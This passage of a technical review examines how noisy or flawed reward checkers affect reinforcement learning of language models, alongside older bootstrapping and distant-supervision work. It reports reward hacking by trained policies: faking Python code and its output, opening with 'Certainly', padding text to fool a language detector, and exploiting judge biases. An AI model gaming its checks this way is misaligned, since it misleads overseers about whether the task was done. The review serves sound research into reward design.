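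Rad and colleagues sum up the case of positive J as "rate, not fate". Errors slow training, so a J of 0.5 needs roughly twice as many steps, but the policy ends up in the same place. This holds only if training can continue indefinitely and nothing else restrains the policy. Many developers also penalise drift from the original model, and training then settles where the effect of the reward balances the penalty. A smaller J weakens the effect of the reward, so the policy settles closer to the original model. El Mansouri and colleagues prove that under such a penalty random errors lead to strictly lower final accuracy, however long training lasts.

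To test the prediction, Rad and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-3B, a small open model, to write Python programs. They treated unit test results as ground truth and flipped them at chosen rates, with eight rollouts per problem, no drift penalty and five runs per setting. Before this training, the model solved about 12.8% of the validation problems.

| J | False positive rate | False negative rate | Problems solved after training |
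|---|---|---|---|
| 1.0 | 0% | 0% | 20.8% |
| 0.7 | 20% | 10% | 18.6% |
| 0.3 | 0% | 70% | 16.0% |
| 0.3 | 70% | 0% | 14.6% |
| 0 | 50% | 50% | 13.4% |
| −0.1 | 60% | 50% | 0.2% |

The direction of change matches the theory, and the drop between J = 0 and J = −0.1 is large. The claim about the end point remains untested, because training stopped after two passes through the data, when the runs with errors were still behind. The error rates were also fixed throughout training, whereas they would change with a reward for naming entities.

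The two runs at J = 0.3 differ, although the formula for the expected reward predicts no difference. Dividing by the standard deviation may explain this. When few answers are right, frequent false positives make the rewards vary more, so the division shrinks the signal more. At the starting accuracy, $J/\sigma$ is about 1.56 with only false negatives and 0.68 with only false positives. The real gap should be smaller, because with so many false negatives about 73% of groups of eight would contain no reward. The same theory implies that the run with only false positives eventually overtakes the other, though the runs were too short to show this. The remaining error shrinks in inverse proportion to the square of training time when there are no false negatives, but only in inverse proportion to training time when there are.

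### Tolerance to random flips and its limits

Plesner, Guzmán and Athalye (2026), in *An Imperfect Verifier is Good Enough*, also trained models to program, using MBPP, a set of short Python problems. In their main experiment, they flipped the test results of all the rollouts in a group at once, which reverses the sign of every advantage. Flipping 20% of groups leaves 60% of the signal on average, the same as a J of 0.6, because 80% of the updates point the right way and 20% point backwards.

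Qwen3 8B scored 0.890 on the validation problems with clean rewards. With rewards flipped in up to 20% of groups, its score stayed within one point. It lost two points at 30% and dropped substantially at 40%. The validation set had only 90 problems, and the confidence interval at 20% runs from a loss of 2.9 points to a gain of 1.8, so a moderate loss at that level is quite possible.

Flipping single rollouts lowered the best score more than flipping whole groups did. With 10% flipped, the best score was 0.864 for single rollouts and 0.891 for whole groups, compared with 0.900 for clean rewards, though the 0.864 comes from only two runs. Both kinds of flip give each rollout the same expected reward, so J alone doesn't explain the difference. Plesner and colleagues point to the division by the standard deviation, which combines the errors in a group in a way that the averages don't capture.

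Other results vary widely. Gupta and Joshi, whose review of 58 studies covers most of this research, describe an experiment in which Lv and colleagues flipped the rewards for some maths questions. With 40% flipped, Qwen2.5-7B still reached 72.0% on the MATH-500 test, against 75.9% with clean rewards. Llama-3.1-8B collapsed with 30% flipped, although J was then 0.4, which should only have slowed its learning.

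El Mansouri and colleagues found losses of 0.2 to 30.7 points. On a maths benchmark, a 30% false positive rate and a 40% false negative rate cut the accuracy of Qwen3-4B from 52.2% to 24.9%, while Llama-3.2-3B hardly changed. Gupta and Joshi attribute part of the losses to the set-up, which had a drift penalty and no limit on update size. In a short test that restored the limit, accuracy with uncorrected errors rose by about six points.

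Some experiments described as "noisy" used errors that weren't random. *When Can LLMs Learn to Reason with Weak Supervision?* (2026) replaced correct reference answers with the model's own most frequent wrong answer, so the same mistake earned a reward every time. In most settings, test scores stayed close to those from training on clean labels with up to 30% of labels wrong. Qwen models tolerated up to 70% on maths and science, but their performance on graph problems degraded at 50%, as did Llama's.

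*Noisy Data is Destructive to Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards* (2026) disputes the evidence for robustness, arguing that an earlier "noisy" dataset contained correct labels. Gupta and Joshi report that, in the paper's own tests, the drop in scores across five maths benchmarks grew steadily from 1.5 points when 10% of the labels were wrong to 9.8 points when all of them were. An entity wrongly included in a reference list would produce this kind of error, because the policy would be rewarded for the same wrong name in every rollout.

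Even the prediction for J = 0 has exceptions. *Probe with Participation Trophies* (2026) trained a version of the open model OLMo-2 on strings of random tokens in place of maths questions, kept the instruction to solve a maths problem, and assigned rewards by coin toss. Accuracy on held-out problems rose from 20.5% to as much as 68.5%. The paper attributes the gain to the prompt drawing out useful behaviour the model already had, which some of the random updates then reinforced. Coin-toss rewards can reinforce behaviour because they make its advantage zero on average, but not in every group. By contrast, when every rollout names every entity, the rewards don't vary, so they can't reinforce anything.

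Gupta and Joshi describe a similar case: random rewards raised Qwen2.5-Math-7B's score on MATH-500 by 21.4 points, and correct rewards raised it by 29.1. One disputed explanation is that the model had already seen the test problems, since it could fill in the rest of more than half of them when given the first 60% of their text. A rise in accuracy under an entity reward is therefore weak evidence that the entities taught the model anything, unless the same model is also trained with random rewards for comparison. This caveat applies to the eight points that Kansal and Jha gained from path credit alone.

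### Delay, plateau or collapse

The random-flip experiments leave out errors that depend on what the policy writes. *Delay, Plateau, or Collapse* (Egashira, Vero and colleagues, 2026) deliberately built such errors into a checker. The researchers chose sums of three to six decimal numbers, such as 332.419 − 993.538 + 740.756, because the exact answers let them always compute the oracle reward. They trained Qwen3-1.7B and OLMo3-7B for 500 steps, with new questions at every step and four rollouts per question.

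The altered checkers made several kinds of mistake. Some flipped results at random. Others rejected correct answers written in a common mathematical format, or accepted wrong answers that were close to the right one. Another kind accepted any response that contained a chosen word. The table shows how often each trained model was right on its first attempt at a new set of questions:

| Checker's error | Qwen3-1.7B | OLMo3-7B |
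|---|---|---|
| No training | 20.6% | 16.2% |
| None | 85.6% | 93.5% |
| Random false positives, 50% | 82.2% | 87.4% |
| Random false negatives, 50% | 84.1% | 80.0% |
| Rejects correct answers in a common format | 85.2% | 93.0% |
| Accepts answers within 10% of the right one | 69.2% | 54.3% |
| Accepts anything containing "Certainly" | 64.3% | 54.3% |
| Accepts anything containing "python" | 0.6% | 2.0% |

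Egashira and colleagues use "delay" for the first pattern, in which the oracle reward rises more slowly than with a perfect checker but reaches a similar level. Most of the random errors had this effect, although OLMo with 50% false negatives was still 13.5 points behind at the end. Systematic false negatives also mostly caused delay, because the models learned to avoid whatever the checker rejected. Even a checker that rejected every answer in English only delayed training. Qwen switched to Chinese, and OLMo padded its answers with repetitive words that misled the language detector.

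In a plateau, the oracle reward rises and then stalls below the level a perfect checker would have produced. When the checker accepted near misses, its false positive rate reached almost 100% by about step 50. Nearly every rollout then earned the reward, so the policy had nothing left to learn from. The "Certainly" checker also caused a plateau. The models opened with the word and then did mostly correct arithmetic. Qwen trained with this checker answered 90.0% of questions correctly at least once in sixteen attempts, against 91.0% when trained with a perfect checker, so it mainly lacked reliability.

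The "python" checker caused a collapse, meaning that the oracle reward eventually fell. The models learned to write something that looked like a Python program and make up its output, rather than just adding the word "python" to an otherwise normal answer. At the start of training they got only about one sum in five right, so writing fake code earned the reward much more reliably than doing the arithmetic.

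The collapse also shows a limit of J. The "python" checker never rejected a correct answer, so J was one minus the false positive rate and could not be negative. Under the theory for random errors, the policy should at worst have stopped improving. But that theory assumes every wrong answer is equally likely to earn the reward. Here some wrong answers earned it every time, and the policy could learn to write those.

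The initial error rate was also a poor predictor of training results. When Egashira and colleagues narrowed the rule to accept near misses on only one side of the right answer, the checker made fewer mistakes at the start, but training went worse than with the wider rule, especially for OLMo. They suggest that the one-sided rule taught the models to overestimate or underestimate.

The main pattern was the same in three repeated runs and in a 32-billion-parameter model. An instruction-tuned model, Qwen2.5-1.5B, behaved differently. It never wrote "python" during training, so that trigger had no effect. But when the checker accepted near misses, the model collapsed at every tolerance tested except the tightest, probably because it could already produce nearly correct answers and got no extra reward for improving them.

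### Conditional advantage

"Certainly" and "python" were equally easy to write, and the checker paid the same for both. To explain why one caused a plateau and the other a collapse, Egashira and colleagues measured how often responses containing a trigger were actually right. They scored each response with a perfect checker, computed its advantage within its group, and averaged that over all responses containing the trigger:

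$$C(t) = \frac{1}{|S_t|}\sum_{i \in S_t} A^*_i$$

Here $S_t$ is the set of responses that contain trigger $t$, and $A^*_i$ is the advantage of response $i$ under the perfect checker. $C(t)$ is called the conditional advantage. It is positive when responses with the trigger are right more often than average, and negative when they are right less often.

They then trained OLMo on 51 checkers, each of which accepted any response containing a particular three-word phrase. All the phrases appeared in 5% to 15% of the untrained model's responses. These four show the pattern:

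| Phrase | Initial frequency | Conditional advantage | Final oracle reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| "to the result" | 12.1% | +0.27 | 0.68 |
| "add the first" | 5.1% | +0.21 | 0.72 |
| "let me verify" | 5.9% | −0.14 | 0.89 |
| "reason step by" | 12.8% | −0.13 | 0.02 |

Phrases with a positive conditional advantage tended to produce a plateau even when they were rare, because they became more common along with correct answers. Rare phrases with a negative conditional advantage, such as "let me verify", tended to disappear before the policy could exploit them, but frequent ones earned rewards often enough to spread. For example, the model trained with "reason step by", a phrase from the prompt, ended up repeating the prompt over and over without giving an answer.

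The damage from a trigger also depends on how reliably the checker rewards it. When the checker accepted "python" responses only 80% of the time, training was much slower but no longer collapsed completely. At 50%, the models didn't exploit the trigger, and training was only slightly slower than with a perfect checker.

### A forecast for naming entities

Nobody in these experiments rewarded a policy for naming entities, so what follows is an inference. In the earlier example, 55% of rollouts name the reference entities, and those rollouts are right 49% of the time, compared with 30% overall. Dividing the difference by the standard deviation of the oracle reward, 0.458, gives a conditional advantage of about +0.42. More generally, when the trigger alone decides the reward,

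$$C = \frac{J\,s^*}{f}$$

where $s^*$ is the standard deviation of the oracle reward and $f$ is the share of rollouts that contain the trigger. C and J then always have the same sign, and both fall to zero as naming becomes universal.

Policies often name the right entities, and the match rates measured by Zhao and colleagues suggest that answers that do so are usually correct. If the pattern in Egashira and colleagues' results holds here, performance is therefore more likely to plateau than to collapse. The policy should improve at first, because finding the entities helps it answer, and stop improving once it names them all.

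This forecast is for a reward based only on naming entities. E-GRPO also rewards correct answers. If every rollout named every entity, correct answers would still receive a reward of 1 and wrong ones 0.3. In a group with both, the advantages would be the same as under ordinary GRPO, so the policy would keep learning from whether its answers were correct, but no longer from the entity credit.

A collapse is still possible in at least two ways. First, coverage may not yet correlate with correct answers early in training, when a frequent trigger with a negative conditional advantage could do the most damage. This happened in the self-play experiments of Wu and colleagues, though the model improved anyway. Second, the policy might find a new way to name entities. Naming correlates with correct answers because an agent that searches and reads comes across the right names as it works. An agent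 that lists twenty plausible names from memory may match just as many but answer correctly much less often. Listing has its own conditional advantage, which an average over all the rollouts that name the entities would hide. If listing is rare at first and usually accompanies wrong answers, it should die out like "let me verify", unless it earns the reward so reliably that it spreads first.

The phrases Egashira and colleagues tested all started at a frequency of 15% or less, far below the 55% in the example. A trigger that is already common reaches its maximum frequency sooner, which leaves the policy less time to learn anything useful. Their instruction-tuned model is another reason for caution, since it collapsed under a rule that only hindered the other models.

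### Leaky tests that did little harm

Errors already in real checkers may be harder to exploit than errors researchers add. Zhang (2026), in *When the Reward Suite Is Leaky*, studied the tests that come with MBPP. Each problem has only about three tests, so some wrong programs pass. These errors are systematic because the same wrong program passes every time.

Zhang trained Qwen2.5-Coder-1.5B on 250 of the problems, using the original tests as the reward in one set of runs and about a hundred additional tests per problem in the other. Everything else was the same, including the five random seeds and the 400 training steps. Models trained on the original tests earned 8.37 points more reward during training. On held-out problems, where Zhang scored both sets of models with the additional tests, they scored 0.20 points lower. Zhang estimates that a gap of more than 0.75 points is unlikely.

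The policy doesn't seem to have learned to exploit the gaps in the tests. False positives made up 14.5% of rewarded programs in the first quarter of training and 15.2% in the last, which is too small a difference to count as growth. On the problem types where errors persisted most, untrained models already produced the same wrong outputs. Zhang also checked all 2,821 rewarded false positives from these runs and found that about 48% were actually wrong. Most of the others had failed because of faults in the additional tests or other problems with the checking.

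In longer runs of 800 steps with two other models, false positives again didn't grow, though one comparison was too weak to rule out a moderate increase. All the models were small, and training improved them by only about two points on average, so a loss of 0.75 points would have been roughly a third of the benefit.

The difference from the "python" checker is probably how widely a trick works, since the word "python" worked on every question. A wrong program that passes the tests for one problem is useless on the next, and the policy sees each problem only a limited number of times. Naming entities falls between these cases. Each question has its own list, so the policy can't earn the reward by repeating a fixed set of names, but a habit of listing likely candidates would work on many questions. How well it worked would depend on how easy the names were to guess.

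Gupta and Joshi found the same broad pattern across the 58 studies in their review. Random errors mostly slowed training, false positives that the policy could learn to trigger led to plateaus or collapse, and systematic errors that it couldn't trigger lowered accuracy gradually or had a limited effect. They conclude that the structure of an error matters more than its rate. They also report that language model judges often approve responses that contain no real answer, and that some policies have learned to produce such responses.

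Whether a policy learns to exploit a flaw also depends on the policy. In one study, researchers gave a judge eight artificial biases. Policies exploited six of them, after 68 to 478 training steps, and never exploited the other two. A test that ended at step 50 would have detected none of the eight.

The review took its distinction between random and systematic errors from Egashira and colleagues, so it applies their framework more widely but doesn't independently confirm it. Of the 46 studies that trained a policy, 44 used a Qwen model, and most of the tasks were mathematical. Gupta and Joshi found no training studies of checkers for agents that carry out long tasks, the setting where Zhao and colleagues use entity rewards.

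## When the learner's own outputs become its training data

Relation extraction researchers were building systems that learned from their own output a decade before Mintz and colleagues labelled their first corpus. Sergey Brin's *Extracting Patterns and Relations from the World Wide Web* (1998) describes one called DIPRE, which started from five book-author pairs. The program found web pages that mentioned these pairs, turned the surrounding text into patterns, and used the patterns to find more pairs, which became seeds for the next round. Researchers call this process bootstrapping.

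The program derived three patterns from the five seeds and used them to find 4,047 author-title pairs. In the next round, it listed "Conclusion" as the author of 242 titles, and Brin deleted these entries by hand. Otherwise, the program would have looked for text in which one of those titles appears near the word "Conclusion". The final list had 15,257 entries, and 19 of the 20 that Brin checked were real books.

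### Semantic drift

Semantic drift is a gradual change in what a category or relation contains, as errors from one round supply the patterns for the next. Steve Lohr described a case in the New York Times in 2010. It involved NELL, the Never-Ending Language Learner, a program at Carnegie Mellon University that extracted facts from the web around the clock:

1. NELL correctly listed pies, breads, cakes and cookies as baked goods.
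2. Its classifier for noun phrases added "Internet cookies" to the list.
3. The sentence "I deleted my Internet cookies" then made "I deleted my" a sign of a baked good.
4. The sentence "I deleted my files" made "files" a baked good.

More errors followed until Tom Mitchell, who led the project, removed the Internet cookies and restarted the category. The bad label on Internet cookies, unlike the one on the Nantes sentence, changed the list that produced later labels.

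Snowball, a system that Eugene Agichtein and Luis Gravano published in 2000, scored each pattern before trusting it. It looked for companies and their headquarters, and assumed that a company has only one. If a pattern finds a known company with the known location, the match is positive. If it finds the company with a different location, the match is negative. The pattern's confidence is

$$\text{Conf}(P) = \frac{\text{positive}}{\text{positive} + \text{negative}}$$

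For example, the pattern "company, comma, place" correctly matches "Exxon, Irving" and "Intel, Santa Clara", but it also wrongly matches "Microsoft, New York-based analyst Jane Smith said". Two of its three matches are correct, so its confidence is 2/3. If two patterns with this confidence find the same company-place pair, Snowball treats their errors as independent and gives the pair a confidence of 1 − (1/3)², or 89%. That is too high if both patterns came from the same bad seed.

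The one-headquarters assumption doesn't work for relations such as "contains", since a country contains many cities. *Minimising Semantic Drift with Mutual Exclusion Bootstrapping* (Curran, Murphy and Scholz, 2007) takes a more general approach. Its system learns several categories at once and allows each term to belong to only one. If the system finds the same term or pattern for two categories, it discards it. Adding a category for computer files could therefore have ruled out "I deleted my" as a pattern for baked goods, but only if the system had also found that pattern for computer files.

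NELL itself combined mutual exclusion with other constraints. Its relations accepted only certain types of entity, so a "plays for" triple needed an athlete and a team. Its extractors used different evidence, such as sentence patterns, lists on web pages and the spelling of names. NELL accepted a fact if one extractor was very confident or if several less confident ones agreed. Carlson, Betteridge and colleagues (2010), in *Toward an Architecture for Never-Ending Language Learning*, report that it collected 242,453 facts in 67 days with an estimated precision of 74%. Precision fell from about 90% for facts from the first third of the run to 71% for the second and 57% for the last. Some of the decline may have come from running out of easy facts, but the constraints did not stop errors from accumulating.

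### Programs that reach the right answer by luck

In semantic parsing, a model translates a question into a small program, and a computer runs the program on a table. If the model learns only from questions and answers, any program that returns the known answer counts as a success. Pasupat and Liang (2016), in *Inferring Logical Forms From Denotations*, give the example of a table of athletics results:

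| Venue | Year | Event | Time | Position |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hungary | 2001 | 400m | 47.12 | 2nd |
| Finland | 2003 | 400m | 46.69 | 1st |
| Germany | 2005 | 400m | 46.62 | 11th |
| Thailand | 2007 | relay | 182.05 | 1st |
| China | 2008 | relay | 180.32 | 7th |

The question is where the last first-place finish occurred, and the answer is Thailand. The right program keeps the first-place rows, takes the last one and returns its venue. But a program that takes the first-place row with the longest time also returns Thailand. So does one that subtracts a year from the date in the last row and looks up the venue for 2007. The last two are spurious programs, which return the right answer for the wrong reason.

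Spurious programs are very common. Pasupat and Liang found that an average of about 25,000 programs per question returned the right answer. In a sample they annotated by hand, an average of only about 3,000 per question were different ways of writing the correct calculation.

A spurious program resembles the story response about Schnitzler, because both contain the right names without the right connection. But the program's answer is correct, so even a perfect check of that answer would reward the program. The mistake would show only when the model was given another table.

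### How an early success crowds out the right program

In *From Language to Programs*, Guu, Pasupat and colleagues (2017) trained a model to carry out instructions, such as moving a man in a yellow hat to the left of a woman in blue. A program that moves whoever is wearing a red shirt to position 1 can produce the same final scene, and rewarding it teaches the model that "yellow hat" means "red shirt". On average, at least 1,600 programs per example produced the right result, and almost all were spurious.

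They compared two training methods. Policy gradient methods, which include GRPO, maximise the expected reward. Maximum marginal likelihood maximises the probability of the right answer, added up over all the programs that produce it. Both change the model in the direction

$$\sum_z q(z)\,R(z)\,\nabla \log p(z)$$

where $p(z)$ is the probability that the model writes program $z$, and $R(z)$ is 1 if the program returns the right answer and 0 otherwise. The gradient $\nabla \log p(z)$ is the change that makes $z$ more likely, and $q(z)$ is the weight on that change. The methods differ only in the weight:

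$$q_{\text{PG}}(z) = p(z), \qquad q_{\text{ML}}(z) = \frac{p(z)}{\sum_{z'} R(z')\,p(z')} \;\text{ for rewarded programs}$$

Suppose the model writes a lucky program 10% of the time and the right one 0.1% of the time. Guu and colleagues point out that a gap of this size can exist before training starts, because a longer program requires more choices and is less likely to come up by chance. The first two rows of the table show the weights under the two methods. The others show a correction that the researchers proposed, which raises each marginal likelihood weight to a power β and rescales the results to add up to 1:

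| Method | Lucky program | Right program | Right program's share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Policy gradient | 0.100 | 0.001 | 1% |
| Marginal likelihood | 0.990 | 0.010 | 1% |
| Corrected, β = 0.25 | 0.76 | 0.24 | 24% |
| Corrected, β = 0 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 50% |

Marginal likelihood helps with hard questions. If both programs were a hundred times rarer, their policy gradient weights would be a hundred times smaller, while their marginal likelihood weights would not change. But marginal likelihood does not correct the imbalance between the two programs, since the lucky one still gets 99% of the weight.

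The imbalance grows over many updates. Suppose a simple policy chooses between the lucky program, the right program and failure, with one adjustable score for each. If it follows the exact policy gradient until the lucky program's probability reaches 90%, the right program's probability is still about 0.1%, and the ratio between them has risen from 100 to about 890. With only one question, marginal likelihood follows the same path faster. With β at 0, the probability of each program would approach 50%.

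Real training makes this worse because it can only reinforce programs that the policy samples. A program with a probability of 0.1% has only about a 3% chance of appearing in 32 samples. And if every rollout in a GRPO group succeeds by luck, nothing pushes the policy toward a better program.

Guu and colleagues therefore changed the search as well as the weights. They used beam search, which builds many partial programs in parallel and keeps the most promising, but sometimes kept a random one instead. The table shows how often three systems reached the right final state after five instructions, in three kinds of scene:

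| System | Alchemy | Tangrams | Scene |
|---|---|---|---|
| Policy gradient | 44.6% | 37.3% | 33.9% |
| Marginal likelihood | 47.3% | 32.2% | 32.5% |
| Random search and corrected weights | 52.9% | 37.1% | 46.2% |

The combined method helped most in Scene, where programs can identify a person by hat, shirt or position, so there are many ways to be right by luck. It did not help in Tangrams, where programs can refer to objects only by their position. No single β was best everywhere. Compared with ordinary marginal likelihood, setting β to 0 raised accuracy by nearly nine points in Scene and lowered it by about eleven points in Tangrams.

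On one training example in Scene, the marginal likelihood model put 89% of its probability on a single spurious program, and at test time it referred to people only by position. The corrected model spread its probability over several programs, and the most likely one was correct.

Equal weights don't distinguish the right program from the 1,600 spurious ones. Guu and colleagues suggest that the model learns the difference across examples. If many instructions mention a yellow hat, the right programs all contain the same translation of that phrase, while the spurious ones contain unrelated translations, whose effects on training tend to cancel out.

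### Altered tables and learned bonuses

Pasupat and Liang also changed the table to separate programs that reach the right answer by luck from correct ones. In one altered version, Germany has a first place with a time of 180.32, and China has a later first place with a time of 47.12. The right program now returns China, and the program that looks for the longest time among first places returns Germany.

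For each question, Pasupat and Liang generated 30 altered tables and chose the five that would best separate the candidate programs. Checking the candidates against a correct program's answers for these tables removed 98.3% of the spurious programs. Using answers from paid crowd workers removed 92.1%, but that figure covers only the questions where the workers' mistakes did less damage. In 11.3% of the examples, the workers' answers eliminated every candidate, and in 9% they eliminated the correct group. Allowing each program one disagreement reduced the 11.3% to 3%, but the check then removed only 78% of the spurious programs. Pasupat and Liang measured how well the check filtered programs and did not train a model on the result.

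Agarwal, Liang and colleagues (2019), in *Learning to Generalize from Sparse and Underspecified Rewards*, measured how training on lucky successes affects an agent's performance. Their agent received written directions through a maze and earned a reward of 1 for reaching the goal. One version learned only from paths that followed the directions. Another also learned from paths that reached the goal without following them. Both solved nearly every training maze. On new mazes, the first reached the goal 92.6% of the time and the second 69.8%, even though the reward had always correctly indicated whether the agent reached the goal.

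The researchers then added a bonus for successful paths that looked purposeful, and had the computer learn what to reward. The method takes a training step using the current bonus, then adjusts the bonus to improve success on separate validation examples. This works because luck on one maze or table rarely carries over to another. In the mazes, it raised the score on new examples to 74.5%, closing about a fifth of the gap.

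On questions about tables, the learned bonus favoured shorter programs and programs that used more of the entities named in the question. This is some evidence for association-based rewards, because entity matches helped pick out programs that reflected the question's meaning. The bonus applied only to programs with the right answer, much like the gated path rewards of Stephen and Jha. Accuracy rose from 43.3% to 44.1% on one dataset and from 74.2% to 74.8% on another, averaged over five runs. Agarwal and colleagues did not test entity matches separately, so the gain may have come from other features.

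### Sentence selectors inside relation extraction

In 2018, two teams applied reinforcement learning to distant supervision. Their policies selected existing sentences to train a relation classifier, so each policy shaped the training data of the model that scored it.

The selector of Feng, Huang and colleagues (2018), in *Reinforcement Learning for Relation Classification from Noisy Data*, goes through a bag and keeps or rejects each sentence. Its reward comes at the end:

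$$R = \frac{1}{|\hat{B}|}\sum_{x \in \hat{B}} \log p(r \mid x)$$

Here $\hat{B}$ is the set of sentences the selector kept, $r$ is the bag's distant label, and $p(r \mid x)$ is the probability the classifier gives that label for sentence $x$. The reward measures how well the classifier agrees with the automatic labels on the kept sentences. If the selector keeps nothing, it receives the average log-probability over all the training sentences, so it gains by rejecting a bag when the classifier gives the bag's label an unusually low probability. *Posterior-regularized REINFORCE for Instance Selection in Distant Supervision* (2019) also used the log-probability of the distant label, but calculated it once for all the kept sentences together.

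Feng and colleagues first trained the classifier on all the distant labels, so it could already have learned their recurring mistakes. Suppose a bag for the "founded" relation has two sentences. One calls a man a managing director of the company, and the classifier gives the founder label a probability of 0.8. The other says in unusual words that he started the company, and the classifier gives the label 0.2. Keeping both sentences gives a reward of −0.92, while keeping only the misleading one gives −0.22. These numbers are invented, but Riedel and colleagues found this "director of" pattern.

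The selector was still useful. In a sample of 300 training sentences, it kept 64, of which 45 had correct labels, and rejected 236, of which 177 had wrong ones. Feng and colleagues give its accuracy as 74%, though rejecting every sentence would have scored 65%. The share of correct labels is better evidence, rising from 35% in the whole sample to 70% among the sentences kept. However, the selector also rejected 59 of the 104 correctly labelled sentences. The researchers labelled 300 sentences by hand to test the classifier. Training with the selector raised its accuracy on them from 60% to 64%, a small gain for a sample of that size.

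Qin, Xu and Wang (2018), in *Robust Distant Supervision Relation Extraction via Deep Reinforcement Learning*, built a separate agent for each of ten relations. The agent marks sentences as false positives and moves them to the negative examples. A new classifier then trains on the result, and the agent's reward is

$$R_i = \alpha\,(F_1^{\,i} - F_1^{\,i-1})$$

where $F_1^{\,i}$ is the classifier's F1 score in round $i$ and α is a constant, set to 100. Qin and colleagues contrast this with the reward of Feng and colleagues, since it depends on how well the classifier performs rather than on its confidence. But the validation set also has distant labels, and the agent filters it in the same way as the training set. The reward therefore measures the change in how well the classifier agrees with labels that the agent has just edited.

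An agent could exploit this by marking every birthplace sentence without the word "born" as a false positive. The classifier would then only have to recognise one word, and its F1 would rise, even though the agent had thrown out sentences with phrases such as "a native of Vienna". Qin and colleagues limited how many sentences an agent could remove in each round, which would restrict this but not prevent it.

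The reported F1 was higher for nine of the ten relations. Retraining four existing systems on the cleaned data also raised their AUC by 0.008 to 0.014. Those AUC gains came from held-out evaluation. A later reinforcement-learning denoiser beat an attention model on this kind of test but scored slightly below it on human labels.

### Majority votes as rewards

Some recent methods train a language model on labels it produces itself. In *TTRL* (2025), the model answers a question many times, the most common answer becomes the label, and each rollout gets a reward of 1 if it matches the label and 0 if it doesn't. As in bootstrapping, the model's outputs in one round determine what it learns from in the next.

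The rewards can be much more accurate than the labels. Gupta and Joshi report that at the start of TTRL training, only 37% of the majority answers were correct, but 92% of the rewards were. Suppose the right answer is 12, and ten rollouts give 7 three times, 12 once and six other wrong answers once each. The label is the most common answer, 7, so the method wrongly rewards three rollouts and wrongly rejects the one that answered 12, but it correctly gives nothing to the other six.

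This protection disappears as the answers converge. If nine of the ten rollouts later answer 7 and one answers 12, every reward is wrong, while the average reward has risen from 0.3 to 0.9. *Tool Verification for Test-Time Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes this loop, in which a popular wrong answer earns rewards and gains votes. *Consistent Paths Lead to Truth* (2025) proves that, for a single question, majority-vote training drives the probability of the model's most likely response towards 1, whether or not that response is right.

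GRPO adds pressure against the minority. If a share $v$ of the group gives the majority answer, the advantages are

$$A_{\text{majority}} = \sqrt{\frac{1-v}{v}}, \qquad A_{\text{minority}} = -\sqrt{\frac{v}{1-v}}$$

When nine of sixteen votes agree, the normalized reward is +0.88 for each majority answer and −1.13 for each of the others. When fifteen agree, the values are +0.26 and −3.87, so a lone correct answer is heavily penalized. *JURY-RL* (2026) gives this as one reason the policy stops exploring other answers.

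Gupta and Joshi describe a majority-vote run from *How Far Can Unsupervised RLVR Scale LLM Training?* (2026) in which the average reward kept rising even though the accuracy of the rewards dropped from roughly 0.80 to 0.48 over some 260 steps. In that study, every reward based on the model's own answers or confidence eventually led to collapse on large training sets. Even the most stable settings collapsed within roughly 1,000 steps.

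*Don't Peek at the Answer* (2026) found a more extreme case, in which the share of correct rollouts fell from 44.0% to 2.4% as the training reward rose. Its explanation is that the questions share one set of model parameters, so rewarding an answer to one question can make that answer more likely for others, until the model gives the same answer to every question. The NELL error spread similarly, through a pattern that applied to more than one noun.

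An average score can hide a loss of ability. Gupta and Joshi cite a study of three models in which majority-vote training made the models lose the ability to solve 21.6% of the problems and newly learn only 0.7%, while accuracy on the first attempt stayed level or rose.

### Why wrong votes can still help

Majority-vote training has also produced large gains. Gupta and Joshi report that it raised the score of Qwen2.5-Math-7B on AIME 2024, a mathematics competition, from 12.9% to 40.2%. This is the same model that improved with random rewards, and here too it may already have been trained on the test problems. Results depend on the model and the subject. In *When Can LLMs Learn to Reason with Weak Supervision?*, a small Qwen model specialised in mathematics trained stably on maths questions, but a general Qwen model got worse on science after a sharp rise in reward, and a Llama model got worse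 on maths while its training reward increased.

If training on a question affected only the model's answers to that question, voting could only make the model more consistent. *Wrong Votes, Right Gradients* (Wilson, Huang and Huang, 2026) explains that voting can do more because each training step combines the updates from a whole batch of questions. At practical batch sizes, a question's own contribution accounts for less than 1% of the change in the model's answers to it. A wrong vote therefore matters mainly if it shifts the model in the same direction as wrong votes on other questions. With four times as many questions, the combined size of unrelated errors only doubles, while the part of the correct signal that the questions share grows fourfold. Guu and colleagues made much the same argument about spurious programs nine years earlier.

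Wilson and colleagues tested this by calculating, for the same rollouts, the update that each reward would produce. They compared its direction with that of the update from correct answers, after removing sampling noise. A score of 1 means the same direction, 0 means unrelated and −1 means opposite. These are the results for Qwen3-1.7B:

| Reward | Wrong rewards | Agreement in direction |
|---|---|---|
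| Majority vote | 7.5% | 1.00 |
| Correct answers, random flips | 20.4% | 1.01 |
| Correct answers, flips chosen by length | 20.4% | 0.29 |
| Correct answers, flips chosen by length | 31.4% | −0.13 |

The 1.01 comes from estimation error. The length-based flips reversed the rewards of the longest correct responses and the shortest wrong ones. Random flips at the same rate did not change the direction of training. Majority voting also scored 1, within the margin of error, on the other four models. For another model, the majority-vote update still made correct answers more likely on 82% of 76 questions where the majority was wrong.

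A reward for naming entities probably behaves more like the length rule than like majority voting. The habit of listing candidates carries over from one question to the next even though the names differ, so its errors could add up across a batch. This is an inference, since Wilson and colleagues did not test an entity reward. Their method could test it before training by scoring the same rollouts twice, once by entity coverage and once by checking the claims, and comparing the two updates.

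The final models differed despite the agreement at each step. Wilson and colleagues trained Qwen3-4B for 20 steps with each reward, then took the most common of 64 answers to each MATH-500 problem. That answer was right on 74.7% of the problems before training, 77.2% after majority-vote training and 84.5% after training on correct answers. Errors from different steps also tended slightly to point the same way, so they accumulated faster than unrelated errors would. This had little effect on the direction of the updates over 20 steps. But the fall in reward accuracy to 0.48 took about 260 steps, and Wilson and colleagues expect errors to build up when training returns to the same questions.

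## Corrections that infer which labels or rewards are wrong

Distant supervision is meant to avoid labelling by hand, so relation extraction researchers looked for signs of error in the data they already had. Some compared the sentences in a bag or counted the entity pairs that a phrase connects. Others estimated how often the labelling rule confuses one relation with another, and in 2025 two teams applied that idea to rewards. Because a wrong label looks like a right one, all of these methods need an assumption about how the errors arise.

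### At least one sentence per bag

Riedel and colleagues replaced the assumption that every sentence in a bag states the relation with the weaker assumption that at least one does. In this kind of problem, called multi-instance learning, the label belongs to the bag and nobody has marked which sentence justifies it.

Their model has one variable $Y$ for the relation between the two entities, and a variable $Z_i$ for each sentence, which is 1 ("on") if the sentence states that relation and 0 ("off") if it doesn't. The $Z_i$ are latent variables, meaning that the training data never shows their values. The model gives each combination of values the probability

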